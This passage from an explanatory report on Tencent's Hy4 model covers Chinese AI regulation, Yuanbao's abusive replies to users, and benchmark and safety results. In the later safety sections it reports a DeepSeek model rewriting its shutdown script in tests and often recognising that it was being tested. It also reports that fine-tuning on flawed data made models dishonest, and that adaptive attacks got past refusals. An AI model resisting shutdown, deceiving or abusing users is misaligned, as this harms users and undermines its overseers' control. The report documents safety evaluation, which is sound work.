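Ten government bodies published ethics review rules on 2 April, effective immediately, as 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) report in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*. Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and review that work, and some high-risk projects affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health also need an expert review. These rules could cover research that the Interim Measures exempt because it provides no service to the public. The CAC also consulted on rules for digital virtual humans,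 but these were still in draft that spring.

### Yuanbao's insults and its user terms

In early January 2026, a user asked Yuanbao to improve the code for a website and received a string of insults ending in "Get lost now!" Tencent checked its logs and said that the user had done nothing to provoke the reply and that no employee had written it. The company called it a rare malfunction, apologised and began an internal review, according to *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (Li, 2026). The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the case under *YuanBao*.

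A similar incident followed within weeks, on Lunar New Year's Eve in February. A man in Xi'an was using Yuanbao to make a greeting picture and asked for about five versions. The early ones were poor but harmless. In the last, Yuanbao replaced the wishes for a happy new year and a smooth career with an obscene insult about the recipient's mother. Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026) reports that Tencent blamed abnormal output in a multi-turn conversation and said it had fixed the problem.

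In both cases, the user had asked for repeated changes. Testing with separate questions can easily miss a fault that appears only after several rounds of correction, and the national standard's test method does not require long conversations. The second case also suggests that the review Tencent promised in January did not find the whole problem, although text and image generation may have failed for different reasons.

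Tencent did not name the model responsible in either of its reported explanations. Yuanbao's primary model was still DeepSeek's at the time, so the January reply in particular may reveal little about Hunyuan. Tencent controlled the service in both cases, including any check on the output before the user saw it.

These incidents show that Yuanbao sent abusive replies to users who had done nothing wrong, but not how often. If 20 million people a day each had one conversation with Yuanbao and one conversation in ten million went wrong, there would be two abusive replies a day, and the public would hear only about those that users posted. Yuanbao could also send abusive replies far more often than that and still pass a test that allows 100 bad answers in 1,000.

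Tencent deliberately claimed broad rights to users' content in Yuanbao's terms, which led to a dispute. In late February 2025, users noticed that the agreement gave Tencent and its affiliates a permanent, irrevocable and free licence to whatever users uploaded and whatever Yuanbao generated for them. Tencent could transfer the licence or sublicense the material to others. *Tencent Grants Users More Rights in Latest Chatbot T&Cs* (Lv, 2025) reports that a novelist called on other writers to stop using the app. DeepSeek's terms, by comparison, left users with all rights to their inputs and outputs, though DeepSeek could use both to improve its service.

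According to the broker's note *腾讯控股（700.HK）* (李 and 吕, 2025), Tencent revised the agreement three times between 1 and 5 March. It first removed the words "permanent" and "irrevocable", then stopped using people's content to improve its models unless they switched on an "experience optimisation plan", which is off by default. In the third revision, it confirmed that users' rights to their content were unchanged. Tencent's head of public relations apologised.

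The final terms are stricter on this point than the national standard, which lets a company train on users' conversations by default if it has a record of their authorisation and they can opt out within about four clicks. Public criticism led to this change in less than a week. News reports on the insults and the terms describe Tencent's apologies and corrections but mention no penalty or court ruling, though that doesn't rule out action by a regulator or a claim by a user.

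### Which duties follow the weights

Most of these duties apply to whoever runs the service. If a company in Berlin downloads Hy4 and offers a chatbot to customers in Germany, the Interim Measures don't require it to file the model, monitor users or handle complaints, because it isn't serving the public in mainland China. European law applies instead. If the company opened its chatbot to users in China, the Measures would apply, because, as Latham & Watkins notes, they expressly cover foreign providers.

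A Shenzhen company that builds a public chatbot on downloaded Hy4 weights is itself a provider. It might qualify for the lighter registration if Hy4 has been filed and the company uses the model unchanged. Retraining the model makes the case for a full filing much stronger, because Tencent's original assessment no longer describes the model the company's customers are using.

As the Interim Measures are worded, publishing model weights does not count as offering a service that generates content. The national standard doesn't set a separate test for it either. Tencent had to satisfy the regulator before putting Hy4 in a public chatbot in China, but these rules did not require a similar check before it published the weights worldwide.

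The standard covers models that run on a user's own device, such as a phone. The provider must activate the service through an official channel, include a module that checks the output and keeps safety logs, and send security updates when the device is online. These requirements depend on the provider keeping a connection to its product, which Tencent doesn't have with a downloaded copy of Hy4.

The standard can still indirectly affect users abroad. Because it tests a model's unprocessed output, Tencent has a reason to build refusals and approved political answers into the model itself, so a user in Berlin, where no Chinese rule applies, may still encounter them.

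## What tests and outside assessments show

Chinese regulators do not publish models' security assessment reports, so the public evidence about Hy4 comes from Tencent's own tests and from outside evaluators. The outside evaluators have mostly measured capability. They place Hy4 among the better Chinese models but well behind the world's best, and some rank it below rivals it beat in Tencent's comparisons.

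### Blind tests and independent rankings

In Tencent's internal blind test of 203 engineering tasks in August, Hy4 preview averaged 2.99 out of 4, against 2.94 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and 2.92 for GLM-5.3. Tencent ran a second blind test on the finished Hy4, in which 213 finance professionals judged 579 tasks. Hy4 scored 3.04, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 2.97, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 both 2.68.

The narrow leads could easily be due to chance. If the gap between two models' scores varies from task to task with a standard deviation of one point, which is plausible on a four-point scale, the 95% margin of error on the average gap is about 0.14 points with 203 tasks and 0.08 with 579. Hy4 preview's leads of 0.05 and 0.07 are well inside the first margin, and Hy4's lead of 0.07 over DeepSeek is just inside the second. Hy4's lead of 0.36 over the other two models is far too large to be chance.

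Employees who use Hy models every day might recognise their style even with the names removed. This is less of a concern in the finance test, because 153 of the 213 judges came from outside institutions. The choice of tasks is a bigger concern, because Tencent had trained Hy4 on tens of thousands of finance tasks drawn from real work and ran the test with its own financial technology division. The result is useful to a fund analyst choosing a model for WorkBuddy, but a rival's model might well win on tasks the rival chose.

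Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gives every model the same tests. Its Intelligence Index combines nine of them, with equal weight on knowledge work, coding, science and a general category, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. DoNews' *腾讯混元Hy4去同福客栈打工，干得怎么样？* (2026) reports that Hy4 scored 35 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, which put Tencent second among Chinese labs. The index is mostly in English, so it may underrate both Hy4 and Kimi, whose users mostly write in Chinese.

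The earlier Hy3 scored 41 against 57 for Kimi K3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (max) vs. Hy3*. Hy4's lower score of 35 doesn't mean that it is worse than Hy3, because the firm has since changed the tests in the index.

Vals AI, another evaluator, also ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro above Hy4. On its index of practical tasks, Hy4 scored 59.35%, up from 53.21% for the preview, and came 13th of 33 models, according to Radar Digital's *Tencent Hy4* (2026). Three of the models ranked above it have open weights: Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. The same three finished behind Hy4 in Tencent's finance test.

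Hy4 does better on Agent Arena, which draws on more than 12,000 sessions where real users gave agents long tasks. The ranking reflects whether the agent finished the task, how satisfied the user was and how reliably the agent used its tools. Hy4 was the top Chinese model and 13th overall, up from 25th for the preview, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy4拿下Arena中国模型第一，实验室排名全球第五但单模型列第13* (2026). Tencent placed fifth in a separate ranking of labs.

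| Test | Run by | Hy4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance tasks, blind ratings | Tencent | 3.04 | 2.68 |
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | 35 | 46 |
| Vals Index | Vals AI | 59.35% | Ranked above Hy4 |
| Agent Arena | Arena | +5.4% | Ranked below Hy4 |

Hy4 beats Kimi in the two comparisons where people judge the work and loses in the two that use a fixed set of tests. That fits Tencent's method of training its models on the failures it sees in its own products. The split isn't perfect, since Hy4 also had the highest score among Chinese models, 31%, on FrontierCode 2.0. This test is one of the nine in the Artificial Analysis index and measures whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code changes.

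Hy4 has a clearer advantage on price. The median Agent Arena task cost $0.57 with Hy4 and about $1.47 with Kimi K3.1 Pro at its highest setting. According to Yicai Global, the Hunyuan team told Reddit users that Hy4 still has significant room for improvement, especially in post-training.

### What the hallucination figures measure

The reported hallucination rates for Hy4 seem inconsistent. Tencent reports 7.2% in internal evaluations, down from 12.95% for the preview, and 9.5% on open mathematics problems. DoNews cites a rate of 89% from Artificial Analysis.

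The 89% comes from AA-Omniscience, a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Models answer from memory, without searching the web. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals to guess.

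Suppose a model with an 89% rate gets 40 of 100 questions right. Of the other 60, it answers about 53 wrongly and declines to answer about 7 (ignoring partial answers). It is therefore wrong on about 53% of all the questions, not 89%. If it got 80 right, the same rate would mean about 18 wrong answers.

DoNews doesn't report how many questions Hy4 got right, so the rate shows how Hy4 behaves when it lacks an answer but not how often it gives wrong answers overall. Even a leading model can have a high rate. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and had a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 46, which implies about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of only 4%, so a model can learn to decline questions it can't answer.

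Guessing explains only part of Hy4's modest place on the Intelligence Index, where the hallucination rate counts for 5% of the score. If Hy4 guessed as rarely as Gemini 4 Carbon, whose hallucination rate was 11%, its index score would rise by about four points, to 39, which is still below Kimi K3.1 Pro's.

Tencent's 7.2% is harder to interpret because the company doesn't define it. The figure appears in a passage about improvements to search, so Hy4 could probably look things up during the test. It may also be a share of all answers, which could make it consistent with the 89%. If Hy4 got 92 of 100 questions right with the help of search and guessed wrongly on 89% of the other eight, it would give about seven wrong answers.

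Tencent also reports that errors from unsupported assumptions fell from 23.1% in the preview to 5.6%. The preview's overall hallucination rate was lower, at 12.95%, so the two rates must measure different things. The improvement over the preview may be real, but neither rate can be compared with another company's.

The mathematics figure is more clearly defined. Tencent gave Hy4 140 open problems, and 9.5% of its claimed solutions were wrong, compared with 14.6% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 19.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy4给出悬置65年几何难题否定答案，并开源全部数学推理轨迹* (2026). Hy4 solved the problem in 26.4% of attempts. In 100 attempts, it would therefore produce about 26 correct solutions and 3 wrong ones, and report failure in the other 71.

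By Artificial Analysis's definition, 3 false claims out of 74 failures would be a hallucination rate of about 4%. Because the definition is the same, the gap between 4% and 89% must come mainly from the task. A model can check a proof step by step and find a missing piece, but it has nothing to check a half-remembered date against. Hy4's record of reporting unfinished proofs is therefore a poor guide to how it will answer a factual question from memory.

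Tencent published Hy4's full reasoning on the 52 problems it solved, so mathematicians can check those solutions. One of the problems was a 65-year-old question in geometry. Hy4 constructed two different convex bodies that produce identical X-ray data from two point sources, which shows that such data can't always identify a shape. The release leaves out the 88 problems Hy4 didn't solve, so outsiders can't fully check how often it falsely claimed success. Hy4 solved a smaller share of the full set than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which solved 59.3%, and it cost more per problem ($4.81 versus $1.55).

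In DoNews' own trial, Hy4 labelled objects in a picture of an inn with 67 numbered boxes and then listed them in a table. Box 52 marked a copper bell and box 53 a trailing plant, but the table listed box 53 as a bell. Anyone using the table for a stock check would have counted the plant as a bell. Such errors do more damage when an agent acts on them, for example by ordering supplies from the table.

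### Safety tests by outsiders

There is much less independent safety testing of Tencent's models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, included one in a February 2026 report on severe risks from AI, but that model, the 80-billion-parameter Hunyuan-A13B-Instruct, predates Tencent's rebuild.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether bad training data in one subject could make a model dishonest in others. The researchers fine-tuned the Hunyuan model and three other open-weight models on answers about mathematics, programming and medicine, some correct and some containing subtle or severe errors. They then questioned each model under neutral conditions, pressured it to answer differently, and counted how often it contradicted its neutral answers.

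Training on the flawed answers made all four models more dishonest, and subtle errors often did as much harm as severe ones. The researchers also mixed flawed medical answers into a clean dataset. Even when only 1% of the data was flawed, dishonesty rose by about 30 percentage points in Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 24 in ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. The report shows the Hunyuan result only in a chart.

The team also simulated training on user feedback. A model that learned from conversations favoured by biased users became more dishonest than one that learned from ordinary users, even though nobody had added deliberately false answers to the training data. The experiment did not test Tencent's own methods, but it is relevant because Tencent improves its models by studying how people use its products.

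These findings matter most for people who download Tencent's weights and train them further. A hospital supplier that fine-tuned a Hunyuan model on carelessly checked medical notes could accidentally make it less honest on unrelated subjects. But the weakness appeared in all four models, so it isn't evidence that Tencent trained its model badly. The experiment also doesn't show how Hy4, which is much larger and newer, would respond.

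The same report tested ten models on autonomous cyberattacks and on manipulating votes, and eleven on whether agents pick up unsafe habits from their own stored experience. None came from Tencent, so the results can't confirm or contradict what Tencent has said about Hy4's cyber abilities.

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, runs a platform that regularly tests models for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. At its launch in 2025 it tracked 15 developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, dates the second version to July 2026. Such repeated tests are useful for a company that releases models as often as Tencent does, because they can show whether dangerous abilities are growing faster than safeguards.

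### DeepSeek's commissioned assessment

DeepSeek went further and commissioned Concordia AI to assess one of its models. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) came out on 26 November, six days after Tencent released Hy4's weights. Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek paid a fee agreed in advance and had no power to revise or veto the findings.

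Concordia tested DeepSeek's model for dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks, biological harm, chemical harm, manipulation and loss of control, with and without external guardrails (filters and other protections around the model). It found that the model was less capable than the leading open and closed models in all five areas, but warned that lower capabilities don't necessarily make a model safer to deploy. The model could help people find and exploit software flaws, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

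The model did worse in other tests. It was clearly more likely than the others tested to attempt persuasion on harmful topics. When attackers adapted their methods to get past its refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The model rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia warns that the model often recognised that it was in a shutdown test, so these percentages may not reflect how it would behave in ordinary use.

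The tests without guardrails are the most relevant to Hy4, because downloaded copies run without Tencent's filters. DeepSeek's percentages don't apply to Hy4, but running the same tests on it would show how much of its safety depends on Tencent's own service and give developers specific weaknesses to fix or guard against.

The safety findings Tencent has publicised for Hy4 come from its own staff. Radar Digital reports that Tencent's Xuanwu and Keen security laboratories examined the model's cyber abilities and that in-house experts did the biology review. These teams may be very capable, and they know training details that an outsider wouldn't, but an outside assessment like DeepSeek's would be more convincing.

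DeepSeek's arrangement has limits too. Concordia tested the model through an API, so its results don't show what someone could do by retraining the weights. If "0813" refers to 13 August, the assessment also appeared more than three months after that version of the model. An outside assessment is more useful if it is finished before the weights are released.

### Company ratings and the US military list

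The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, grades AI companies on their safety practices in its AI Safety Index. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies, including Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Zhipu, but not Tencent. Tencent's omission does not imply poor safety practices, and the edition also predates Hy4.

In January 2025 the US Defense Department added Tencent to its list of "Chinese military companies", which US law requires it to keep. The list covers companies that the department believes are owned or controlled by the Chinese military or contribute to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. Tencent called its inclusion a mistake and said it was neither a military company nor a military supplier.

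The department revises the list periodically, so the 2025 decision alone doesn't establish Tencent's status in December 2026. A listing restricts the department's contracts and purchases, but it doesn't prohibit private American companies from using Hy4. The criteria concern Tencent's ties to the Chinese state and armed forces, not the safety of its models.
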